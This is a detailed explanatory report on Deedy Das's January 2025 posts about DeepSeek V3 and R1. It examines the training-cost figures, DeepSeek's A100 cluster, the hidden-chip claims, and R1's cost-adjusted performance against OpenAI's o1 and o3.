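# Deedy Das on DeepSeek V3 and R1, December 2024 to January 2025

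## Deedy Das and the two DeepSeek releases

Deedy Das is an investor at Menlo Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, and writes about AI for a large audience on X. In late January 2025 he commented publicly on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models V3 and R1 had come close to the best American ones at much lower prices. The two releases cast doubt on the belief, behind much of the investment in US technology, that leading models require enormous sums of money and vast numbers of chips. Das discussed DeepSeek's chips and training cost, how R1 compared with the models of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), the fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price, and the danger to US labs.

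### Das and Menlo Ventures

Das was an engineer before he became an investor. According to Menlo Ventures' *Deedy Das*, he earned two computer science degrees at Cornell and then spent five years in technical jobs at Facebook and Google. At Google he helped improve how search interprets queries and built the feature that shows sports scores. He then joined the founding team of Glean, which makes AI software for the workplace, and led its main AI product, Glean Assistant. While he was there, Glean grew from fewer than ten employees to more than 300 and reached a valuation of $2.2 billion.

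He joined Menlo in early 2024 and was a principal in January 2025. Menlo Ventures' *Celebrating Deedy Das’ Promotion to Partner* (2025) announced his promotion that September. This background gave him practical knowledge of how companies build products on language models, but by Menlo's description, it did not include training a leading model.

His firm, Menlo Ventures, also had money at stake because it had invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. Menlo and Anthropic jointly run the Anthology Fund, a $100 million pool for AI startups. Menlo noted that Das was closely involved in launching the fund, and *Deedy Das*, a profile from the business school INSEAD, lists him as one of the fund's leaders.

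A cheap rival model that anyone can download puts pressure on Anthropic's prices, so Menlo had a reason to want DeepSeek's achievement to look small. Any doubts Das cast on DeepSeek's costs or scores should be read with that in mind. His remark that DeepSeek was a threat to US labs is a little more credible because it was uncomfortable for his own firm. But in 2025 Menlo also invested in OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models from competing providers and probably benefits from cheap new ones.

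### DeepSeek and its owner

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, the founder of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Liang had been accumulating Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology site 36Kr, Liang argued that Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked the confidence and organisation to do original work. He hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities and let them choose much of what they worked on.

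DeepSeek was known in China for low prices well before Americans took much notice. Its previous model, V2, set off a price war in 2024 with ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all far larger companies.

In *Is DeepSeek the Worst Nightmare for VCs?*, which includes Das's only known press interview on the subject, Bergman reported that High-Flyer was still DeepSeek's only investor in January 2025. Das estimated there that an American startup with DeepSeek's record would already be worth as much as $10 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek had closed its first financing round, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors, and was seeking more money at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, close to $70 billion. DeepSeek had released several more models in the eighteen months between the two figures, so the later one does not show that Das's guess was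 too low when he made it.

### V3 and the mixture-of-experts design

DeepSeek posted V3's model files on 25 December 2024 with no announcement or documentation. The programmer Simon Willison was among those who noticed, and he called the release "very significant" in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. The technical report followed on 26 December.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. Willison gave 685 billion, which includes a small auxiliary module stored with the main model. V3 was much bigger than the largest model Meta had released, Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. But V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, the unit of text that language models read and write, often a short word or part of one.

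A design called a mixture of experts makes this possible. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture of experts divides most of a layer's parameters into separate blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. V3 has 256 of these experts in a layer and uses eight per token. The next token may go to a different eight, so a long text uses most of the model.

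Computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so V3, with 37 billion, needs roughly an eleventh as much as Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. This saving applies in both training and use. It is one reason DeepSeek could report a training cost below $6 million, a figure that covers only the final training run.

A known weakness of this design is that if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others stand idle and those experts learn little. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which evens out the load but slightly diverts training from predicting text. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on adjusting each expert's routing score up or down according to how busy that expert had been. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the technical report for *DeepSeek v3*, identified the model's extreme sparsity as the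 main thing DeepSeek had done, along with fitting the software closely to its particular hardware.

That close fit made V3 awkward to run elsewhere. The router can select any expert at any time, so all 671 billion parameters must be in memory even though few are used at once, and the files take up 688 gigabytes. One developer whom Mowshowitz quotes got the model running on eight high-end AMD chips within days. It produced 17 tokens a second, about a tenth of the speed he expected, and slowed to two a second on very long texts.

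V3 did better on public benchmarks than in private tests. Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, judged from the published benchmarks that it was comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model. It came second to OpenAI's o1 on a public programming test. On a private test of 10,000 short prompts that checked whether models follow instructions, V3 scored 51.7%, compared with 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 64.9% for Claude. Users also complained that it repeated itself. Mowshowitz concluded that V3 was plausibly as good as GPT-4o and not as good as Claude. That seems the safer reading, because developers can tune a model for well-known public tests but not for tests they have never seen.

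### Open weights and prices per token

DeepSeek published V3 and R1 with open weights, so anyone may download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights private and sold access to their models through their own services. Much of the press coverage called DeepSeek's models "open source", and so did Das. The term is loose, because DeepSeek did not release its training data, as Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) pointed out in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek*. According to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, V3's licence also barred, among other things, military use, harm to minors and the generation of false information.

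Because the weights were open, customers could use the models without dealing with DeepSeek. The search company Perplexity soon offered them from data centres in the United States and the European Union, and Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue. A lab can set the price of a closed model because nobody else can supply it, but any company with enough chips can sell an open-weight model, so competition holds the price near the cost of running it.

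Companies that offer a model as a service usually charge per token, with a higher rate for the text the model writes (output) than for the text the user sends (input). From February 2025, after a cheaper introductory period, DeepSeek charged $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. Summarizing a 10,000-token report in 1,000 tokens would cost 0.38 cents on V3 and 4.5 cents on Claude, nearly twelve times as much.

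### R1, the reasoning model

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model that works through a problem in a long chain of text, trying approaches and checking steps, before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024 and announced a successor, o3, in December. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November, so people who followed the field knew it was coming.

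DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can verify the results. People do not have to write worked solutions for every problem, and the model learns to write long chains of working largely because they raise its success rate.

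Although V3 was released first, a forerunner of R1 helped to make it. The V3 report, which Willison quotes, describes how DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models" into V3, training it partly on text that an earlier, internal reasoning model had written. V3 then served as the base for the public release of R1.

Reasoning complicates price comparisons because the user pays for the reasoning as well as the answer. If a model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before the 1,000-token summary in the example above, the request would cost about 1.5 cents at V3's rates instead of 0.4 cents. Buyers therefore need to know the cost per task, which depends on both the price of a token and the number of tokens the model uses. Two models with the same token prices can differ several-fold in cost on the same problem, and a model with cheap tokens can lose much of its advantage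 by using many more of them. Mok put R1 on a par with o1 at about a tenth of the price, but that ratio holds for a whole task only if the two models write chains of reasoning of about the same length.

### From Christmas to 27 January

Most of the public reaction came a month after V3, although V3 was the model with the startling cost figure. The sequence ran as follows:

- **25 December 2024:** DeepSeek posts V3's weights.
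- **26 December:** It publishes the technical report, with the training cost. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* remarked that most of the Western AI world was on holiday at the time.
- **Second week of January 2025:** DeepSeek releases a free chatbot app for phones.
- **20 January:** It releases R1, which users of the app can try at no charge.
- **25 January:** Downloads of the app reach 1.6 million, by the count in Fortune (2025).
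- **27 January:** The app stands first among free apps in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia's shares fall 17%, as Fortune (2025) reported in its account of the sell-off.

The delay suggests that the news about training costs was not enough by itself to move the market. Specialists had been discussing the figure since the day the report appeared. By late January, DeepSeek also had a reasoning model to compare with o1 and an app that let people without technical knowledge judge the quality for themselves.

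### The record of Das's commentary

Little of Das's commentary survives, and all of it comes from the end of this sequence. Three of his X posts from late January are preserved in archived lists of reactions to news stories, without any replies or follow-ups they may have had. Business Insider published the interview with Bergman just after Nvidia's shares fell, and the magazine Entrepreneur reprinted it. The article quotes two sentences from Das, reports his estimate of DeepSeek's value, and mentions Menlo's stake in Anthropic alongside the quotation.

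Searches found no post by Das on V3 from December 2024 and no view count for any of the three January posts. Mowshowitz's round-up of first reactions to V3 quotes more than twenty people but not Das. This is weak evidence that Das said nothing about V3, since the round-up reflects only what Mowshowitz happened to read.

Menlo Ventures credited Das with more than 200,000 followers on X in September 2025, and according to the INSEAD profile, his writing has had over 100 million views in total. Neither figure shows how many people read his DeepSeek posts, because the follower count dates from eight months after them and the view total covers every subject he has written about.

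## The training-cost figure and the question of the 10,000 chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says it used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for sale to China. Das is not known to have disputed the cost figure. He asked about 10,000 older A100 chips that DeepSeek owned and apparently had not used to train V3.

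### How the $5.576 million breaks down

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, accounts for 96% of the cost. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s and needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 55 days. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, appears to have cost only $10,000. But some of the text for that stage came from DeepSeek's internal reasoning model, and as Interconnects noted, the total leaves out the computing that went into that model.

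The $2 rent is hypothetical. DeepSeek and its owner High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the United States banned their export to China in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post, so DeepSeek probably paid no rent. At $30,000 each, the market price that Interconnects gives for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure. Rent is still a fair way to price a single run, because the chips were available for other work after two months.

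DeepSeek itself said that the figure mainly leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, engineers train a model with one feature removed or changed to see whether that feature helps. Such tests can be large. Before training V3 in FP8, an 8-bit number format, DeepSeek tried the method on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens. The figure also omits salaries, data collection and hardware purchases, because it is only chip time multiplied by a rental rate.

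### Outside checks on the GPU-hours

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, checked the figure against the model's size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the reported pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is a mediocre 23% of the peak speed Epoch assumed for an H800, and Epoch concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

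Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to V3 and gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours. According to Interconnects, Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million GPU-hours, between eleven and twelve times V3's pre-training time, which is consistent with the roughly elevenfold difference in computation per token.

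Epoch took the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, from DeepSeek's report and considered it normal for a model of V3's size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* instead uses a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a close figure of 13.4 trillion. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the published weights, but outsiders cannot verify the token count. Even if DeepSeek had used twice as much text, the run would have cost about $11 million at the same rent, so DeepSeek could not plausibly have hidden hundreds of millions of dollars by misreporting the token count.

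The figure was low by American standards, but the gap was smaller than many comparisons implied. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* warns that companies choose which costs to count, and that a self-funded lab with limited access to chips has reason to publish the smallest number it can. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". That would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times as expensive to train as V3. Amodei did not give an exact number, and he had a commercial interest in making the gap look small.

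### Das's post and the August 2024 paper

In his post, Das pointed to a little-cited DeepSeek paper from August 2024 that described a machine with 10,000 A100s. He noted that DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and asked why it had not used the A100s. This is his only known post about how DeepSeek trained V3. Readers could take the post as an engineering question or as a hint that DeepSeek had used more hardware than it admitted.

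The paper exists and Das described it correctly. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) presents the machine Fire-Flyer 2. Its authors worked at DeepSeek and included the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer built the machine in 2021, when most of the models its engineers trained had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory.

Fire-Flyer 2 has about 1,250 servers, each with eight A100s. To save money, the engineers bought A100s as ordinary plug-in cards instead of Nvidia's DGX servers, in which fast links connect all eight chips. Their servers reached about 83% of the DGX's speed in arithmetic tests at 60% of the price. The engineers saved even more on the network. Each server has one network card for computing and storage traffic, compared with nine in a DGX, and the whole machine needs 122 network switches instead of 1,320. The team estimated that these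 choices halved the cost of construction.

When DeepSeek turned to language models, its engineers added bridges between pairs of A100s within each server. DeepSeek then used the machine to train several of its earlier language models. The machine was therefore not secret, and it could train at least some language models, so Das's question is reasonable.

### Peak speed and number formats

The two clusters had similar theoretical peak speeds. The table uses Nvidia's rating for the A100 and Epoch AI's assumed peak for the H800. Chip speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and cluster speeds are in millions of trillions.

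| Cluster | Number format | Peak per chip | Peak of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 16-bit | 312 | 3.1 |
| 2,048 H800s | 16-bit | 750 | 1.5 |
| 2,048 H800s | FP8 | 1,500 | 3.1 |

Models are usually trained with 16-bit numbers, and in that format the A100 machine has twice the peak speed of the H800 cluster. FP8 closes the gap, since an H800 can process twice as many FP8 numbers per second as 16-bit ones, and each takes up half as much memory. The A100 has no circuits for FP8 arithmetic, so it gets no such gain.

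FP8 is hard to use in training because eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values. If one number in a large group is unusually big, scaling the group to fit it squeezes the others towards zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, and regularly moved partial sums into a more precise format. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In the trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

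The H800s probably compared better with the A100s than the table suggests. Epoch assumed the plug-in version of the H800, but DeepSeek describes servers with the links that Nvidia uses for a faster version, whose peak speed is about a third higher. An and colleagues also measured 220 trillion operations per second on their A100s, below the rated 312 trillion. Even so, a machine with 10,000 A100s had enough raw speed to train V3 in a few months if its chips could be kept busy.

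### The links between chips

Keeping the chips busy would have been difficult because a mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips. In each of V3's 58 mixture-of-experts layers, the data for every token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and the results have to travel back.

Epoch AI estimated the traffic for the outward journey alone at about 10²⁰ bytes over all of pre-training, on the pessimistic assumption that all of it crosses the network between servers. DeepSeek's H800 cluster could move 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, so this traffic would take about eleven days. On Fire-Flyer 2, eight A100s share one network card that carries 25 gigabytes per second, or about three gigabytes per second for each chip. Fire-Flyer 2 has almost five times as many chips as the H800 cluster but less than a third of its total network capacity, so the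 same traffic would take 37 days. The return journey and the second pass through the model, which calculates the adjustments, would make both times several times longer.

DeepSeek hid most of this delay on the H800s. It sent each token to at most four servers, used the faster links inside each server to move it between chips, and scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was moving. Those internal links carry 160 gigabytes per second and connect all eight H800s in a server. In Fire-Flyer 2 the fast bridges connect only pairs of chips, so the same method would have been much less effective.

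The paper that Das cited contains much of this answer in its plans for future hardware. An and colleagues explain that training a mixture of experts depends on fast traffic among all the chips, and they propose servers with one network card for every chip instead of one for every eight. They had trained a small mixture of experts, with 16 billion parameters, on Fire-Flyer 2. When they increased the number of chips sixteen-fold, from 40 to 640, training became only about twelve times faster. V3 is about forty times larger than that model and would have put far more strain on the network.

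Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, reached a similar conclusion in Interconnects. He thought the 2,048 H800s were probably DeepSeek's most effective cluster for pre-training, and that its other chips were in different places or were not connected well enough. In his view, DeepSeek would have used more chips at once if it could.

### The A100s and the cost of R1

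DeepSeek did use A100s in its research, according to the training-cost supplement to the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the journal Nature published in September 2025. DeepSeek wrote that it had used them with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters to prepare for the R1 experiments. The results made it confident enough to apply the method to the full-size model on H800s.

A Reuters report carried by CTV News called this the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s, but DeepSeek's engineers had described all 10,000 in the August 2024 paper, which Das had publicized eight months before the Nature article appeared.

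The supplement also gives the cost of turning V3's base model into R1, again at $2 an hour:

- **R1-Zero**, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone: 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000.
- **Creating example answers for later training:** 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000.
- **R1 itself:** 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000.

The total for R1 is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. Some headlines presented this as the full cost of R1, but Scientific American noted in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. By DeepSeek's method of counting, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.87 million, which excludes the preparatory work on the A100s.

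The $294,000 was lower than outsiders had expected. Epoch had estimated about $1 million in January, assuming that the model generated about 65,000 answers at each step, though it warned that it did not know the number. The supplement gives 512. The research firm SemiAnalysis was further off in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which argued that DeepSeek had left R1's computing out of the original paper because the number would reveal that it had more chips than people believed. But the reported run used only 512 H800s, a quarter of the V3 cluster, and took less than twelve days of computing for R1-Zero and R1 combined. These figures come from DeepSeek, and generating data and testing methods may have taken much more computing.

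### Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending

The cost of one run is a poor measure of what DeepSeek spent to become able to carry it out. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that the experiments behind V3's pre-training used two to four times as much computing as the reported run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at the same rental rate. He estimated that running DeepSeek for a year, including chips and staff, cost closer to $500 million. He called the $5.576 million figure useful for judging training efficiency but deceptive as the price of the model.

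Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. They put its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs. They compared quoting $6 million as V3's cost to quoting the price of one part as the price of a whole product. SemiAnalysis based these estimates on its own research into chip supply, not on DeepSeek's accounts, and the gap between $500 million and $1.6 billion shows how uncertain they are.

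None of this contradicts Epoch's finding that the GPU-hours are plausible, since a lab can spend $5.6 million on a final run after spending hundreds of millions on chips, staff and experiments. Das's post supports this reading because the $5.576 million leaves out the 10,000 A100s, which are a large investment and the best documented part of DeepSeek's hardware. But Das did not estimate total spending, and the A100s alone do not establish SemiAnalysis's much higher totals.

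### The claim of 50,000 hidden H100s

Some commentators went further and called the reported training cost false. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of US export controls. If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on such a cluster, the reported GPU-hours and cost could be far too low.

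The number resembles SemiAnalysis's estimate, but that estimate covers a different set of chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and warned that not all of them were H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives their breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell to China. The 10,000 A100s are counted separately. Even the estimate of 10,000 H100s is disputed, and NSDPI (2025), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips unsubstantiated.

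DeepSeek may well have had some H100s. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that it had obtained "large volumes" of them after the export controls took effect, as CTV News reported. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The officials' claim does not show that DeepSeek trained V3 on H100s.

V3's design suggests that it did not. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and spent less effort working around slow links. Owning many chips also would not make the reported GPU-hours false, since 50,000 chips running for 56 hours add up to about 2.8 million GPU-hours.

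Das's post does not support the claim that DeepSeek had hidden H100s. He wrote about A100s, which High-Flyer bought in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek's own engineers had published the details. Das showed that DeepSeek had more hardware than the V3 cluster, but he offered no evidence that it had used any of the extra hardware for V3's final run.

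## R1 against OpenAI's o1 and o3 at equal cost

In January 2025, people usually described R1 as equal to o1 at a small fraction of the price. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that R1 was 27 times cheaper, at $2.19 per million output tokens against $60 for o1. Das went further, writing that R1 was both "25x cheaper" than o1 and better at the same cost than o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. He named two tests: Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

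The published ARC-AGI results do not support Das's claim, because the cheapest o3 result cost hundreds of times as much per puzzle as R1's. His claim is plausible on Codeforces for o3-mini, a smaller model in the same family, but unsupported for o3 itself.

### R1 and o1 on the same tests

The table gives the main scores from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. All are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

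| Test | Content | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
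| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, the subjects best suited to its training method. It was well behind o1 on factual questions and on Aider's editing tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run. The team had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from official reports, so small differences between the two models' scores mean little.

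People who used both R1 and o1 mostly ranked R1 slightly lower. Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, judged its output "still a notch below o1" in quality and further behind o1 Pro, a version that uses more computing power for each answer. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called DeepSeek's model really good but not generally better than o1 or Claude. After a couple of days of testing, Understanding AI's reviewer rated R1 equal to Google's latest reasoning model but below o1 Pro, which required a $200 subscription. Mowshowitz also quotes a user who complained that in longer exchanges R1 attributed its own statements to the user.

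R1 did better in blind votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. With the site's correction for style, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January. But none of these rankings takes cost into account. Someone who pays a twenty-seventh of the price may accept a slightly worse answer, and can also afford to ask several times.

### Score as a curve

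A reasoning model usually scores higher when it writes more before answering, or when it answers many times and a program picks the most common answer. Both methods cost more money, so which of two models is better at equal cost can depend on how much is spent. One may score higher at a few cents per task while the other reaches a higher maximum with more spending. Das's statement could therefore be true at low cost per task even though o3 had much higher top scores.

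ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, dismisses scores reported without costs as "marketing, not science" in its June 2025 review, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

DeepSeek probably beat o1 at equal cost in competition mathematics. In DeepSeek's own tests, the experimental R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems with one answer each, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the majority of many answers. o1 scored 79.2%. At R1's token price, sixteen answers cost less than one o1 answer of the same length.

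### Price per token and cost per task

Placing a model on such a curve requires data on its token use as well as its prices. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), published on 29 January, reports how many tokens each model used per puzzle and how much they cost. According to LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI*, each puzzle in the test shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The scores below come from 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private.

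| Model | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

OpenAI's o1 cost the same per token at all three effort settings, but a puzzle cost three times as much at high effort as at low because the model generated three times as many tokens.

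At low effort, o1 cost only about seven times as much per puzzle as R1, although OpenAI charged 27 times as much per token as DeepSeek. The two models used nearly the same number of tokens, so ARC Prize must have assumed a higher price for R1 than DeepSeek's. Six cents for 6,000 tokens comes to $10 per million, more than four times DeepSeek's rate. Outside companies that ran R1 on their own chips charged more than DeepSeek did, and one user in Mowshowitz's review mentions $8 per million at the American host Fireworks. At DeepSeek's price, R1 would have cost about 1.3 cents per puzzle, and o1 would have been about 33 times as expensive.

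R1 cost more to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on PlanBench, a test of planning, even though Claude's output tokens were nearly seven times as expensive. Mowshowitz noted that Claude's bill was about a fifth of R1's, presumably because Claude wrote far fewer tokens. However, Claude did badly on the test.

Mowshowitz thought R1 was only about ten times cheaper than o1 for people who wanted just the answer, since they also had to pay for R1's reasoning. That correction seems mistaken, because o1's users paid for its reasoning too. At $60 per million tokens, 7,000 cost 42 cents, almost exactly what ARC Prize reports for o1 at low effort.

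Cost per task still reflects only what the buyer pays. The software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed out that OpenAI, as the established supplier, charged what customers were willing to pay. R1 could therefore be much cheaper for customers than o1 without being much more efficient to run.

### The claim about ARC-AGI

The archived copy of Das's post is missing its chart, so it is unclear which results he plotted, how he estimated costs, or whether he counted o3-mini as o3. The only public ARC-AGI results for the full o3 were the preview ones in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

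o3's cheaper preview result cost more than 300 times as much per puzzle as R1's, and well above the roughly $5 that ARC Prize paid people to solve one. o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, and even one would have cost more than $3. No o3 result existed at R1's cost, so any comparison at equal cost had to extend o3's curve far below its lowest known cost.

Extrapolating from o3's scores counts against Das. Between $20 and $3,400, o3's score rose by 11.8 points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in cost. If that trend held at lower costs, o3 would score about 62% at six cents, almost four times R1's score. But the trend might well have broken down before then, because six cents buys only 1,000 tokens at o1's token price, which leaves little room for reasoning. o3 might have failed almost every puzzle on that budget. Das would then have been right, though the published data could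 not show it.

The dollar figures for the o3 preview were rough because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. ARC Prize's first estimate works out to $60 per million tokens, o1's rate. It later put the same six-attempt run at $200 a puzzle, and then at $26, as it switched to the prices of newer OpenAI models, but all of these estimates are far above six cents.

OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles, an advantage R1 is not known to have had. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without that training.

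### The claim about Codeforces

Codeforces rates competitors on an Elo scale, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points implies about ten wins for every loss. R1's rating of 2,029 put it ahead of 96.3% of human competitors. According to Willison's live notes from OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024, o3 was rated 2,727, and o3-mini was rated 1,697 at low effort, 1,997 at medium and 2,073 at high.

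OpenAI also plotted these ratings against cost, so a comparison like Das's was possible in principle. But the costs were estimates. According to the chart's title, OpenAI based o3's cost on o1 and o3-mini's on o1-mini.

R1's rating falls between those of o3-mini at medium and high effort. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, days after Das's post, and LLM Stats lists its output tokens at $4.40 per million, twice R1's price. If the two models used about the same number of output tokens per problem, R1 did as well as o3-mini at half the cost. *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports slightly higher ratings for the released model, 2,036 at medium effort and 2,130 at high, which hardly changes the comparison.

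The full o3 was rated 2,727, about 700 points above R1. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* noted that this rating relied on a consensus vote over an undisclosed number of attempts, so the cost of reaching it is unknown. No rating is known for o3 on a budget as small as R1's.

The ratings also come from different contests. DeepSeek tested R1 on ten Division 2 contests, which are for less advanced competitors. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used the harder Division 1 contests and rated an early version of o3 at 2,724 and o1 at 1,673. o1 is rated 1,891 in OpenAI's December chart and 2,061 in DeepSeek's table. Because o1's rating varies by almost 400 points between sources, the 32-point gap between R1 and o1 doesn't show which was better. The 700-point gap between R1 and o3 is harder to attribute to the choice of contests.

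Some of o3's lead may have come from running code, which R1 could not do while it worked. The o3 model wrote and ran programs to test its solutions, and sometimes checked a fast program against a slow but simple one.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was smaller, had a different architecture and used less computing power. OpenAI had also not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. Its results are therefore an imperfect test of what Das wrote about the unreleased model.

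The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, and the foundation left that result off its leaderboard. The June review lists a full high-effort score of 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle. At that setting, o3 cost about eight times as much as R1 and gave nearly four times as many correct answers.

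The 50 cents probably reflects a lower token price than at launch. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, o3 cost $1.22 per puzzle at low effort in April, but only $0.83 at high effort in the June review.

ARC Prize's published results still did not include o3 at six cents a puzzle. The closest OpenAI model in cost was o4-mini, a small model released alongside o3. At low effort, it scored 21% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and R1 scored 15.8%. On ARC-AGI-2, it cost five cents per puzzle and R1 cost eight, though both solved fewer than 2% of the puzzles. Within three months of Das's post, OpenAI was therefore selling a model that cost about as much as R1 and did somewhat better on these puzzles. By June, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached 33.3% on the original puzzles for under four cents each, and DeepSeek's May update of R1 had reached 21.2% for 4.6 cents.

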